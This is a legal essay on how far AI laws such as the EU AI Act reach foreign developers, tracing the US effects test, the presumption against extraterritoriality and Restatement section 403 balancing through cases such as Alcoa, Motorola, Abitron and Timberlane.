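# How far AI rules reach foreign companies: effects tests, balancing of interests and the EU AI Act

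## When a state may regulate a company abroad

A state regulates extraterritorially when it applies its law to people, companies or events outside its borders. Competition authorities and criminal courts have done this for about a century, and legislators now build it into laws on artificial intelligence. For example, a developer in California might train a large AI model on servers in the United States, and people in France might use the model or be harmed by someone else's use of it. California has a statute on developers of the most capable models, and the European Union has its AI Act, which applies directly in France. The company may have to obey both laws, and no treaty settles which should give way if they conflict.

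American courts developed an effects test, under which a state may regulate conduct abroad because of its consequences at home. Section 403 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987) added a duty to consider the interests of other states. The *Restatement* is a systematic summary of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. The EU AI Act instead covers a foreign company on the basis of certain fixed facts, such as offering a model on the Union market, with no case-by-case weighing of foreign interests.

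In international law, "state" means a country, so California counts here as part of the United States. The EU is not a state, but it legislates for its 27 member states, and its claims to regulate foreign companies meet the same objections as a state's.

### What frontier AI rules require

Frontier AI rules apply to developers of the most capable models and address large-scale harm, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack on essential services, or a system that escapes its developer's control. The duties are fairly similar across these laws. Developers must assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents to a public authority. The AI Act also requires them to protect the model against theft, especially of its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. California's statute relies more on disclosure and requires developers to publish a safety framework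 and follow it.

AI models and their effects cross borders. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it to another continent. A company can serve French users from a data centre in Oregon. If somebody uses a model to make a pathogen, the people who fall ill may live in a country where the developer never had a customer.

A less obvious reason, but a more important one for jurisdiction, is that most of these duties concern work the developer does once, at home, for all markets. A French labelling rule could apply only to the French version of a product. A security rule cannot be limited in this way, because securing the model's weights on a server in California protects them for every market. When the EU regulates the testing or security of such a model, it therefore regulates how engineers in California do their jobs, for the benefit of users everywhere.

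### Prescribing, adjudicating, enforcing

"Jurisdiction" covers three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to apply its law to given persons or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to bring a person or a dispute before its courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel compliance or punish breach, and it normally stops at the border. A state can have the first two powers without the third. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook on international law, gives an example: the United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even where American law properly governed the dispute and the court had power over the defendant. By the same reasoning, the EU may be entitled to apply the AI Act to the Californian company but would still need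 the United States' consent to send inspectors to its offices.

Adjudication is the least restricted of the three. French courts accept some suits simply because the plaintiff is French, and American courts accept some because the defendant was served with papers while visiting the country. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, observe that other states think such practices exorbitant but do not protest against them as illegal. They refuse to enforce the judgments instead. Within the EU, however, member states may use these grounds against defendants from outside the Union, and other member states must recognise the resulting judgments. A French user might therefore sue the Californian developer in Paris and collect in Germany, even if an American court refused to enforce the same judgment.

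Dodge, Roberts and Stephan led the drafting of the jurisdiction chapters in the Restatement (Fourth) of 2018, which partly replaced the Restatement (Third). They conclude that, apart from immunities, customary international law does not limit adjudication. Kamminga (2020), however, holds in *Extraterritoriality* that a court, like a legislature, needs a sufficient connection between its state and the events abroad.

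Disputes often arise only when a state tries to enforce its law. But as Gerber (1984) points out in *Beyond Balancing*, the rules on prescriptive jurisdiction determine which states may attach legal consequences to the conduct, and therefore how often such disputes happen.

### The link a state needs

The leading judgment on how far a state may extend its laws arose from a collision in August 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish collier on the high seas and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting it to do so. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided for Turkey on its president's casting vote. The majority held that a state may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission,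 but has wide freedom to apply its own laws to events abroad wherever no rule forbids it.

Few lawyers now accept the second half of that holding as it stands. Kamminga finds no support for it in the practice of states, which do look for a sufficient connection, and the Restatement (Fourth) requires a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates. Serdy (2026) defends the result on a narrower ground. The deaths occurred aboard a Turkish ship, so part of the offence took place somewhere that the law treats much like Turkish territory, and France and Turkey both had jurisdiction. Later treaties reversed the outcome for collisions but did not reject the idea that two states can have authority over the same event, which Serdy regards as an ordinary consequence of dividing the land among states. The Californian developer therefore cannot rule out French or EU regulation by showing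 that the United States has authority over it, because France, or the EU on its behalf, may have authority as well.

States rely on a short list of grounds:

- **Territory.** A state may regulate what happens within its borders. The United States can regulate the training run. The EU can regulate what the company does in Europe, such as signing up customers there.
- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its own nationals wherever they act. For companies, American statutes go by the place of incorporation, the principal place of business, or both. Moving the training abroad would not free the developer from American law.
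- **Effects.** A state may regulate conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect within its territory.
- **Protection of the state.** A state may punish a narrow class of acts abroad that threaten its security or basic functions. Espionage and counterfeiting are the standard examples.

Two further grounds matter less here. Some states claim authority because the victim was their national, which remains contentious outside certain grave crimes, and any state may punish piracy, genocide and a few comparable offences. The protective ground seems a weak basis for AI rules, even those meant to stop a model from helping someone attack a power grid. Kamminga warns that the conditions for using it are ill-defined, and a duty to file risk assessments is very different from a law against spying.

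Europe's claim therefore rests mostly on territory and effects, which are easy to confuse. The International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body on the subject, distinguished them in 2006, in a passage that the American Society of International Law reproduces. A claim is territorial if at least one constituent element of the conduct occurs inside the state, and it rests on effects if the conduct occurs wholly abroad and only its consequences reach the state. A developer that sells access to French customers has done part of the regulated act in France. But if a developer has never offered its model in Europe and somebody uses its stolen weights to attack a French hospital, the developer has done nothing in France, and France would have to argue from effects alone. That claim is much harder to make, even though this developer may well be the more dangerous of the two.

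A claim of jurisdiction is not necessarily lawful because it rests on a listed ground. Kamminga calls the idea that it is far too simplistic, and notes that states pick whichever principle suits the policy at hand. The United States favours the effects principle, which generally helps its commercial policies, and is very critical of universal jurisdiction, which could put American officials in foreign courts. A territorial link can also be weak. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, asks whether a payment between foreigners has a genuine connection with the United States merely because it is in dollars and clears through an American bank. A similar question arises under the AI Act, which can apply when an AI system's output is used in the Union. If a consultant in Texas drafts a report with an AI system and emails it to a client in Paris, it remains to be decided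 whether that email is enough.

### What "effects versus balancing" runs together

The effects test and the balancing of interests address separate questions, though lawyers often present them as rivals. Gerber separates the questions by asking how State B might object when State A regulates conduct in State B because of its consequences in State A.

If the EU is State A and the United States is State B, the United States could raise three objections. It could say that effects never give a state authority, which was long the British position. It could accept that effects can give authority but say that these effects are too slight. Or it could concede that the effects are substantial and still object that European rules on how an American company trains its models intrude on American interests that the law ought to protect. The first two objections concern Europe's link to the conduct, while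 the third concerns the United States' own interests. Gerber, writing about competition law, found that states complained most often of intrusion, but that the law at the time did not recognize this complaint because legality depended entirely on the regulating state's link to the conduct.

Section 403 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* was an attempt to make room for balancing interests. It limits claims based on effects but does not replace them. Section 402 lists the grounds on which a state may regulate, including effects, and opens with the words "Subject to § 403". Section 403 then bars a state from using its authority unreasonably "even when one of the bases for jurisdiction under § 402 is present". A state therefore needs a link to the conduct before any interests are weighed, and even with a good link it may have to hold back. The choice is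 between an effects test alone and an effects test with a further check for reasonableness.

It makes a large difference whether a legislature or a court applies the check. A legislature can weigh foreign interests once, in advance, when it chooses which facts bring a foreign company under the statute, while a court can weigh them case by case, with a particular company and sometimes a protesting government before it. Section 403 is addressed to "a state", so on its face it binds legislatures as much as courts.

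### Comity

The Restatement (Fourth) moved this check from international law to comity, the respect that one state's courts or lawmakers show another state's laws and interests without a binding duty to do so. States hold back for many reasons, but their restraint becomes customary international law only when it is general and consistent and they believe the law obliges them to it. Otherwise, as Dodge and colleagues explain, it is comity. Dodge (2019), in *International Comity in the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, points out that most comity doctrines in the new Restatement give judges no discretion, although people tend to equate comity with discretion. These doctrines can be as firm as any other domestic rule. They count as comity because each country may change them as it likes.

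In 1987 the American Law Institute presented reasonableness as a rule of international law. In 2018 it presented it instead as a principle for reading American statutes, which courts may use to find further limits on a statute's reach. Ryngaert thinks the change invites parochialism, because judges who ask what Congress wanted will begin from American interests and can call an interference with another country reasonable even where that country's interests outweigh them. Yet Ryngaert concedes the drafters' main point, that too few states have balanced interests out of a sense of legal duty to make balancing custom, and would rest it instead on general principles such as proportionality and non-intervention. Dodge (2021) replies in *A Modest Approach to the Customary International Law of Jurisdiction* that the new Restatement keeps reasonableness at the international level, in the requirement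 of a genuine connection. That seems a much weaker protection, because a state with a genuine connection would meet the requirement however much stronger another state's interest might be.

### Unilateral and multilateral approaches

An older disagreement about what a court should do underlies these questions. *Extraterritoriality and Conflict of Laws Theory* (Dodge, 1998) sets out the two positions. Under a unilateral approach, a state considers only the purpose and reach of its own law, and applies that law if it covers the conduct, even if another state's law may also apply. Under a multilateral approach, a court asks which state's law should govern, using a standard that every state could use, and tries to assign each activity to one state alone.

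The effects test is unilateral, and so are the AI Act's fixed triggers, which a European regulator can apply without consulting American law. Balancing is multilateral, though section 403 is only partly so. It accepts that two states may both reasonably regulate the same company. If their rules conflict, a state should defer only if the other's interest is clearly greater.

Dodge argues that courts should take a unilateral rather than a multilateral approach, applying a statute wherever doing so serves its purpose, because this promotes international cooperation. Legislatures tend to regulate too little in fields like competition law, and unilateral courts correct part of the shortfall. Over time, a moderate amount of conflict also gives governments a reason to negotiate, which they lack when courts prevent every conflict. As evidence, Dodge cites the history of American competition law,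 where conflict between overlapping regimes led to cooperation.

Gerber, writing fourteen years earlier, saw mostly damage in the same field. A former American official estimated that foreign governments had lodged five diplomatic protests against American cases for every expression of support. Britain, France, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had passed blocking statutes, which forbid companies to cooperate with American proceedings or deny effect to American judgments. Gerber proposed a legal principle of non-interference that would protect the other state's interests directly, instead of unilateralism or balancing by itself. The two accounts can be reconciled, because protests and blocking statutes are the kind of pressure that Dodge expects to make governments negotiate. There is still dispute over how long the bargaining takes and how much harm companies and alliances suffer in the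 meantime.

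## How the effects test works in United States law

The American effects test grew out of competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade among the American states "or with foreign nations". Congress did not specify whether this covered agreements that foreigners make abroad. In 1909 the Supreme Court read the Act as largely limited to conduct within the United States, and dismissed a suit between two American banana companies over events in Central America. A later case about aluminium established the opposite view.

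### The aluminium cartel

In 1928 a new Canadian company, Aluminium Limited, took over most of the foreign properties of the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa). Three years later it joined a French, a British, a Swiss and two German producers in a Swiss company called the Alliance, which gave each member a production quota. At first the quotas did not cover exports to the United States. In 1936 the members replaced the quotas with royalties. A member that produced more than its free allowance paid a charge that rose with the excess, and the members shared the proceeds. Metal bound for the United States now counted towards the allowance, so a member that had used up its allowance would have to pay its rivals if it made more aluminium for American customers.

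The United States sued, and the case went to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, because too many Supreme Court justices had disqualified themselves. The appeals court found that Alcoa itself had no part in the Alliance, so the agreement was made abroad and only among foreign companies. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand held that the Sherman Act still covered it.

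Hand wrote that an American court "cannot look beyond our own law", so he asked only whether Congress had meant to impose liability and whether the Constitution allowed it to. But he also thought that courts should read general words in a statute in light of the limits that nations customarily observe. Custom did not protect the cartel, because it let a state punish even foreigners for conduct abroad that had consequences within its borders which the state condemned.

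Under Hand's test, the Act applies only if the parties intended to affect American imports or exports and their agreement actually did so. Without the intent requirement, the Act would have covered almost any cut in supply in Europe or South America, because trade carries the effects to the United States. Hand was sure that Congress had not wanted the diplomatic trouble this would cause. He did not decide whether the Act covered agreements that were meant to affect American imports but failed to, and assumed for the sake of argument that it did not.

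Intent was easy to find, because the members had changed their rules in 1936 to cover American imports, but an effect was harder to establish. The trial judge had found no significant effect, because imports rose from an average of about 15 million pounds before the change to about 33 million after it. Hand pointed out that American production had risen faster, from 96 million pounds to 262 million, so imports fell from 15.6 to 12.6 percent of domestic output. He treated that fall as a reason to infer nothing from the rise in tonnage, not as proof of an effect. Because the evidence was inconclusive, the result depended on who had the burden of proof. Hand ruled that once the government had shown intent, the company had to show that the scheme had not worked, because it knew the facts better than the government did. The company failed to do so and lost, so the leading case on actual effects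 was decided without proof of an effect.

Section 402(1)(c) of the *Restatement (Third)* is broader than Hand's test. It covers conduct that "has or is intended to have substantial effect" in the regulating state, so either intent or effect is enough, while Hand required both. Hand was working out how much Congress had chosen to prohibit, whereas section 402 sets out how much a country may prohibit, subject to section 403.

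### What Congress wrote in 1982

For decades after *Alcoa*, the effects test in competition law was judge-made, and judges did not all apply it the same way. Congress tried to settle the matter with the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982. McIntyre recounts in *The FTAIA's "Domestic Effects" Exception* that the question of foreign conduct had gone without a clear and consistent answer for the 90 years since the Sherman Act.

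The 1982 Act, now section 6a of title 15 in the U.S. Code (2011), starts by taking foreign commerce out of the Sherman Act and then puts some of it back. A court works through it roughly as follows:

1. **Is this import commerce?** If the defendants sold the goods into the United States, the exclusion does not apply and the Sherman Act governs as usual.
2. **If not, did the conduct have a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" in the United States?** The effect may be on domestic commerce, on imports, or on the business of an American exporter.
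3. **Does that effect give rise to a claim under the Sherman Act?** It is not enough that the conduct had some effect in the United States and also hurt the plaintiff. The Supreme Court applied this requirement in *Empagran* (2004) to keep out foreign buyers whose losses abroad were independent of any harm in America.

Congress thus replaced Hand's requirement of intent with foreseeability, which is easier to prove because a plaintiff need not show what a cartel's members intended. It also required the effect to be "direct", a word that Hand had not used and Congress did not define. The appeals courts disagree about its meaning. McDermott Will & Emery's *FTAIA and Foreign Sales* explains that the Ninth Circuit, which covers the west coast, requires the effect to be an immediate consequence of the conduct. The Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, requires only a "reasonably proximate causal nexus".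 The Second Circuit adopted the looser reading in 2014 at the federal government's urging, according to Cartel Capers, a blog on cartel enforcement.

The difference matters most when there is a step between the conduct and the harm, such as a factory in a third country building a price-fixed part into a finished product. Much of what Americans buy contains foreign parts, so a loose reading of "direct" could bring a large share of world manufacturing under American competition law.

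### Motorola's panels

*Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corporation* (2014) shows how the requirements work together. Several Asian manufacturers of liquid crystal display panels had agreed on prices. Motorola and its ten foreign subsidiaries bought the panels for mobile phones, and Motorola sued the manufacturers in Chicago. Judge Richard Posner divided the panels by the route they had taken.

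| Share of panels | Route | Outcome for Motorola's claim |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | Motorola bought the panels and received them in the United States | Import commerce, so the Sherman Act applied |
| 42% | Foreign subsidiaries bought the panels, built them into phones and sold the phones to Motorola for resale in the United States | The court assumed a direct effect, but held that the effect did not give rise to a claim |
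| 57% | Foreign subsidiaries bought the panels, and the phones were for sale abroad | No effect on American commerce |

Motorola put the total value of the panels at over $5 billion. If the percentages apply to value, the surviving part of the suit concerned about $50 million of panels, and the part disputed on appeal concerned about $2.1 billion.

In the end, the court did not distinguish between these panels by whether their effect was direct. Its first opinion, of March 2014, had called the effect of the 42 percent too remote. The court later vacated that opinion and ordered a full hearing, according to Paul, Weiss' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Antitrust Claims Based on Foreign Purchases*. In the second opinion, of November 2014, Posner thought the effect might well be direct. An earlier decision of the same court had ruled out conduct that "filters through many layers and finally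 causes a few ripples" in the United States, but these panels went only from manufacturer to subsidiary to Motorola. The court amended the November opinion in January 2015 but kept the core of its reasoning, according to Patterson Belknap's *Seventh Circuit to Motorola*.

The effect on American prices may still have been small. Posner imagined a phone that costs a Motorola subsidiary $100 to make, including $10 for the panel. The subsidiary sells it to Motorola for $120, and Motorola sells it to an American customer for $150. If the cartel raises the panel's price by 20 percent, to $12, and the subsidiary and Motorola each pass on the $2 increase, the customer pays $152, or 1.33 percent more. Whether Motorola loses anything depends on what competing phone makers do. Motorola's own expert reported that the company had raised its American prices by more than its subsidiaries had raised theirs.

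The claim for the 42 percent failed on the last requirement of the 1982 Act. The subsidiaries had paid the inflated price abroad, so they could sue under the law of the countries where they or the manufacturers did business. Motorola only owned the overcharged companies and, as a buyer of finished phones, was an indirect customer. American competition law generally denies damages to both owners and indirect customers. Motorola answered that it and its subsidiaries were a single enterprise. Posner replied that this enterprise would then have bought its panels and suffered its injury abroad. Motorola also treated its subsidiaries as separate companies for tax purposes.

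The government could still act against the manufacturers. Posner read the requirement of a direct, substantial and foreseeable effect as determining whether anyone has broken the law, and the requirement that the effect give rise to a claim as determining who may sue. The Justice Department had already won a criminal conviction against AU Optronics for fixing the prices of the same panels. *Extraterritoriality and Input Cartels* criticises this result, arguing that the same conduct should not fall within the Sherman Act when the government sues and outside it when a private company does. It also argues that Congress meant the 1982 Act to favour suits by injured Americans.

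Posner drew the distinction partly for diplomatic reasons. Foreign governments had filed briefs objecting to Motorola's suit. The Justice Department considers such governments' views before it brings a case, and its lawyer told the court that it had reached an accommodation with them. A private plaintiff has no reason to consider those views. So although the 1982 Act does not require judges to weigh foreign interests, prosecutors weigh them to some extent when choosing cases. A narrow reading of who may sue gives prosecutors more control over which cases are brought.

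### The presumption that comes first

Hand treated the general words of the Sherman Act as reaching foreign conduct up to the limits of international custom. The Supreme Court now instead applies a presumption against extraterritoriality, under which a federal statute covers only domestic conduct unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The presumption is old, but its strength and content have changed repeatedly, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *The New (Old) Presumption Against Extraterritoriality* (2023) describes. Three decisions since 2010 set its present form.

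In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), foreign investors who had bought shares in an Australian bank on a foreign exchange sued under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main American provision against securities fraud. They alleged that the bank's Florida subsidiary had falsified figures that inflated the share price. Congress had not addressed frauds abroad in section 10(b), so for about forty years lower courts had applied their own tests, asking whether significant conduct or effects had occurred in the United States. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected those tests because they had no "textual basis", as the Corporate Counsel Business Journal's article *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* reports. The Court held that a statute does not apply abroad unless it clearly indicates that it does.

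The investors could still point to deceptive conduct in Florida. The Court answered that section 10(b) covers purchases and sales of securities, and these had happened abroad, so the conduct in Florida did not make the case domestic.

Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court turned this reasoning into a two-step test in *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016). The European Community, acting for its member states, had sued under RICO, the American statute against organised crime. It alleged that an American tobacco company had taken part in laundering drug money through cigarette sales, and that this had harmed state-owned cigarette businesses in Europe.

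At the first step, a court asks whether the statute gives "a clear, affirmative indication that it applies extraterritorially". The statute need not say so expressly. RICO met this test in part because it is built on a list of other crimes, some of which, including certain money laundering by Americans, expressly cover conduct abroad. If there is no such indication, the court moves to the second step and identifies the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct Congress wanted to regulate or the interests it wanted to protect. The case counts as domestic, and may proceed, only if the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

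The Europeans still lost, because the Court held by four votes to three that RICO's separate provision for private suits contained no indication that it applied to injuries abroad, and so required an injury in the United States. Courts apply the two steps to each provision separately, so one section of a statute can reach further than another.

A statute that passes the first step reaches as far as Congress provided, and the court never considers its focus, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) explains. Such a statute does not acquire an effects test either. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon* criticizes the Supreme Court for giving judges a detailed method for deciding whether a statute applies abroad but very little help with what to do when it does. Ten years after the decision, the Transnational Litigation Blog still described *RJR Nabisco* as the leading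 authority on the presumption against extraterritoriality.

### Effects without American conduct

Neither case settled what happens when conduct abroad causes harm in the United States, the situation for which Hand had devised the effects test. The U.S. Supreme Court settled this for trademarks in *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023). Hetronic, an American company, makes remote controls for construction equipment in a distinctive black and yellow. Some of its former distributors in Europe began selling products under its brand that contained other firms' parts. Most of their sales were in Europe, but some were directly to American buyers. A jury awarded Hetronic about $96 million for infringement worldwide, and the appeals court upheld liability for all of it because the effects in the United States were strong enough to give the country an interest in the case.

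All nine justices voted to set that judgment aside, but they split five to four on the reason. Justice Sotomayor, writing for four, thought that trademark law is concerned with consumer confusion, and would have applied it to foreign conduct likely to confuse consumers in the United States. Justice Alito's majority held that such confusion was not enough, because Congress had prohibited a particular act, the use of a mark in commerce, and that act had to take place in the United States. If likely effects could make a case domestic, Alito wrote, the presumption would be "nothing more than a muzzled Chihuahua". A statute that did not mention foreign conduct would then reach further than some statutes that Congress had expressly applied abroad, such as the competition law in *Hartford Fire* (1993), which required an actual effect.

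Hetronic also relied on the trademark statute's definition of commerce as all commerce that Congress may lawfully regulate, since Congress may regulate commerce with foreign nations. The majority held that this definition was not enough to make the statute apply abroad, as the Court had previously held for words like "any" and "every". The European Commission had taken the same side as the majority in a brief, calling it "unseemly" for American courts to police infringements in Germany. Its objection relied on treaties under which each country protects trademarks in its own territory, and no comparable treaties exist for AI.

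How strict *Abitron* proves to be will depend on where courts decide an act took place. Justice Jackson joined the majority, but in a separate opinion that no other justice signed, she gave the example of a German company that sells handbags in Germany under a name resembling an American brand. If American students bring the bags home and carry them, the company has done nothing in the United States. If the students later resell the bags in the United States, Jackson would treat the company as using its mark in American commerce, even though it never sold anything to an American shop. On that view, a foreign company can act in the United States through goods that other people take there, and some of what an effects test used to cover would count as domestic conduct.

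The Transnational Litigation Blog warns that the majority's approach is dangerous for statutes meant to prevent harm. Requiring domestic conduct does little damage when Congress cares about the conduct itself, but when Congress wants to prevent harmful effects, the requirement may exclude the very cases it had in mind. The post's author had filed a brief supporting Sotomayor's position, but the criticism seems right, and it applies especially to laws on dangerous technology.

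### Who wrote the effects test

Judges created effects tests for competition law, securities fraud and trademarks, but only competition law still has one that rests on *Alcoa*. *Morrison* ended the test for securities fraud, and *Abitron* ended its equivalent for trademarks. The 1982 Act probably explains the difference. The Sherman Act is no more explicit about foreign agreements than the securities and trademark statutes are about foreign frauds and brands, but in the 1982 Act Congress assumed that the Sherman Act reaches some conduct abroad and set conditions for when it does.

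Congress has put similar language in other statutes. The FTC's *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics* notes that the Federal Trade Commission Act's provisions on foreign commerce parallel those of 1982. The statute on swaps, a type of financial derivative, also has an effects clause. Within a month of *Morrison*, Congress passed a provision for securities fraud abroad that has "a foreseeable substantial effect within the United States". It covers only cases brought by the government, so private investors remain bound by *Morrison*. Similarly, in *Motorola*, the government could prosecute a foreign cartel, but an American company could not recover its losses.

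### A silent AI statute

Suppose Congress required every developer of a frontier model to test it for dangerous capabilities and protect its weights, without mentioning foreign developers, and a company in Paris trained such a model but did neither. Under *Alcoa*, a court might have asked whether the company's failures had intended and actual effects in the United States. Today the court would start with the presumption against extraterritoriality, and the word "every" would not rebut it. The court would then look for the statute's focus. Congress's purpose might be to protect Americans from an attack, but after *Abitron* the court would also have to ask where the relevant conduct took place. If that conduct is testing and securing the model, it took place in Paris, and the statute would probably not apply, even if people in the United States were harmed.

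The outcome could change if Congress instead prohibited anyone from offering an untested model to customers in the United States. The regulated act would then be the offer, which a French company selling subscriptions in Ohio would commit in Ohio. The case would be domestic even though the company should have done the testing in Paris. Congress could therefore influence engineering work abroad without any effects test, by setting conditions on access to the American market.

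This drafting would not cover a developer that stays out of the American market. If thieves used the Paris company's stolen weights to attack an Ohio hospital, only a clear provision on foreign conduct could reach the company. Congress might borrow the 1982 wording for such a provision. The effect on the hospital would be substantial, and it might be reasonably foreseeable, especially if the company's own risk assessment had discussed theft. The 1982 wording also does not require intent, whereas Hand's test would have excused the company because it never wanted the attack.

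The likely obstacle is the requirement that the effect be "direct". The company's poor security led to the harm only because a thief and an attacker each chose to act. A court that reads "direct" as requiring an immediate consequence would probably find for the company, but one that requires only a reasonably proximate causal connection might not, because security rules exist to prevent theft.

An effects test also raises a problem of timing. A cartel's effect on prices can be measured while the cartel is operating, and a court can then award damages or order it to stop. A frontier AI rule, however, is meant to apply before any harm occurs. If the statute covered foreign developers only after their conduct had an actual effect in the United States, a duty to secure model weights would begin only after an attack. Congress would therefore have to refer to likely effects and specify how likely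 they must be and who decides. Congress may still write such a test after *Abitron*, which bars courts from reading one into a silent statute.

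## How section 403 weighs the interests of states

Under both Hand's test and the 1982 Act, a court looks at effects in the United States. Neither requires it to consider the interests of the country where the conduct took place. The Ninth Circuit added that requirement in 1976 in *Timberlane*, a case about a sawmill in Honduras, and section 403 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* made it a general rule in 1987.

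### A sawmill in Tegucigalpa

Williams (1983), the second trial judge in *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America*, recounts the facts. Timberlane was an Oregon partnership that sold lumber wholesale and wanted a new supply because timber was running short in the American Northwest. In 1971 its partners found Lima, a family firm that ran a mill in the Honduran capital and was close to failure. Lima owed about $250,000 to the Honduran branch of Bank of America, which held a mortgage over the whole business. Lima also owed its workers back wages, and their union took over the mill's equipment to settle the debt. In January 1972 a Honduran company that Timberlane's partners had set up bought the equipment from the union.

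The bank's lawyer thought this sale had not given the company good title. The bank passed its mortgage to Casanova, a competing mill that was also a creditor of Lima, and Casanova passed both claims to a collector named Caminals. The Honduran courts held that the mortgage still bound the equipment, put custodians in charge of it and approved security police to guard the mill. Caminals bought the equipment in a court-ordered sale in 1975 for about $190,000. Timberlane meanwhile sued in San Francisco under the Sherman Act, alleging that the bank had conspired to keep Timberlane's lumber out of the American market to benefit Honduran firms the bank financed.

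The first trial judge dismissed the suit, and the Ninth Circuit revived it. Judge Herbert Choy called the effects test "incomplete because it fails to consider other nations' interests", as the Transnational Litigation Blog reports, and replaced it with three questions:

1. Did the conduct have some effect on American foreign commerce, or was it meant to?
2. Was the burden on that commerce serious enough to amount to a violation of the Sherman Act?
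3. Are the interests and links of the United States strong enough, compared with those of other nations, to justify applying American law?

The first question is easier to satisfy than the "direct and substantial" effect test that many lawyers then favored. Choy thought that test would sometimes let in cases that a court should leave alone and sometimes keep out cases that no other country would object to. The third question was the main limit on jurisdiction. To answer it, a court had to weigh seven factors, listed in *Prescriptive Comity* (Childress and Silberman, 2024): the degree of conflict with foreign law or policy, the nationality and location of the parties, how far either state could secure compliance, the effects in the United States compared with those elsewhere, any explicit purpose to harm American commerce, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much of the conduct took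 place in the United States.

Hand had required intent, and Choy kept it as one consideration among several. But Choy's list also compared the size of an American effect with effects elsewhere. A loss of $10 million in the United States might satisfy an effects test whatever happened in other countries, while under *Timberlane* it would count for less if the same conduct had cost Honduras $100 million. Courts applying an effects test did not formally consider conflict with foreign law, the parties' nationality or the prospects of enforcement, although Choy believed that judges had often taken them into account without admitting it.

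Choy took most of the list from *Antitrust and American Business Abroad*, a 1958 book by the law professor Kingman Brewster. Weighing interests had since become respectable in the conflict of laws, the rules for deciding which state's law governs a private dispute linked to several states. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, a 1971 restatement of those rules gave Choy the confidence to apply the method to competition law.

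### Ten factors and a disagreement

Three years later the Third Circuit adopted the method in *Mannington Mills v. Congoleum* (1979). Both companies made vinyl flooring in New Jersey. Mannington alleged that Congoleum had obtained foreign patents by giving patent offices false test data, and that it should be liable under American competition law because such conduct would count as fraud in the United States. Although no foreign company was involved, the suit affected foreign interests because a ruling for Mannington would in effect penalise the use of patents that other governments had granted.

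Judge Weis, writing for the majority, expanded the list to ten factors. One addition, noted in LexBlog's summary of the case, was whether the plaintiff had a remedy abroad. Others were the likely effect on foreign relations, whether a treaty had dealt with the matter, and whether the United States would accept a similar order from a foreign court. That last factor is a useful check on a judge's bias towards the home country, because it requires the judge to consider the order from the other country's position. The trial court had not gathered the evidence needed to weigh these factors, so the appeals court sent the case back.

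Judge Adams agreed that foreign interests could matter, but thought that a court with jurisdiction under the Sherman Act may not decline it out of comity, so any foreign interest must bear on whether jurisdiction exists. In Adams's view, foreign interests became significant only when foreign law required something that the Sherman Act forbade. Section 403 later followed Weis in using many factors, and Adams in treating them as part of whether a state has authority at all.

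### The text of section 403

Subsection (1) is the bar on unreasonable regulation. It applies only where the person or activity has connections with another state.

Subsection (2) tells the decision maker to evaluate "all relevant factors, including, where appropriate", eight that it lists. Put as questions, they are:

- (a) How much of the activity takes place in the regulating state, or how substantial, direct and foreseeable are its effects there?
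- (b) What ties, such as nationality, residence or business, connect that state with the person mainly responsible for the activity, or with the people the rule is meant to protect?
- (c) What kind of activity is it, how important is it to that state to regulate it, how far do other states regulate it too, and how widely do they accept that somebody should?
- (d) Have people formed justified expectations that the rule would protect or upset?
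- (e) How important is the rule to the international political, legal or economic system?
- (f) Does the rule fit the traditions of that system?
- (g) How far might another state have an interest in regulating the activity?
- (h) How likely is a conflict with another state's regulation?

Effects therefore enter the analysis twice, since they can give a state a basis for regulating under section 402, and their strength helps to decide under factor (a) whether it may use that basis. The list omits Choy's factors on enforcement and purpose, although intended effects still count under section 402. Factors (c) to (f) are broader than anything in Choy's list. Under factor (c), for example, a state can more easily justify extending a rule abroad if most other countries have a similar one.

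Andreas Lowenfeld, a law professor in New York, was the reporter, or principal drafter, of the sections on jurisdiction. His *Conflict, Balancing of Interests, and the Exercise of Jurisdiction to Prescribe* (1995) explains how the last two factors differ. Another state's interest under factor (g) is relevant even if both states want the same thing. A likely conflict under factor (h) weighs more heavily, because it means the two states differ in their aims or methods. Lowenfeld compares both factors to a yellow light. The stronger they are, the more the regulating state needs to show under factors (a), (b) and (c), but neither is conclusive, even if the other state has a strong policy of encouraging what the regulating state wants to prohibit.

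Under subsection (3), if both states pass this test but their commands conflict, each must evaluate the other's interest as well as its own, and "should defer to the other state if that state's interest is clearly greater". The official commentary limits this rule to cases in which a person cannot obey both laws. If one country requires a multinational company to keep its accounts on a cash basis and another requires an accrual basis, the company can keep two sets of books, so subsection (3) does not apply. The two countries' policies may still conflict in a way that counts under factor (h).

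The 1981 draft was stricter than the final text. *Reasonableness as a Limit to Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Gans, 1985) describes the draft as treating a state's rule as unreasonable if it would force someone to violate another state's reasonable rule. Under the final text, a state may insist on its own rule in that situation unless the other state's interest is clearly greater. When the interests are roughly equal, neither state has to give way, and the company remains subject to conflicting rules.

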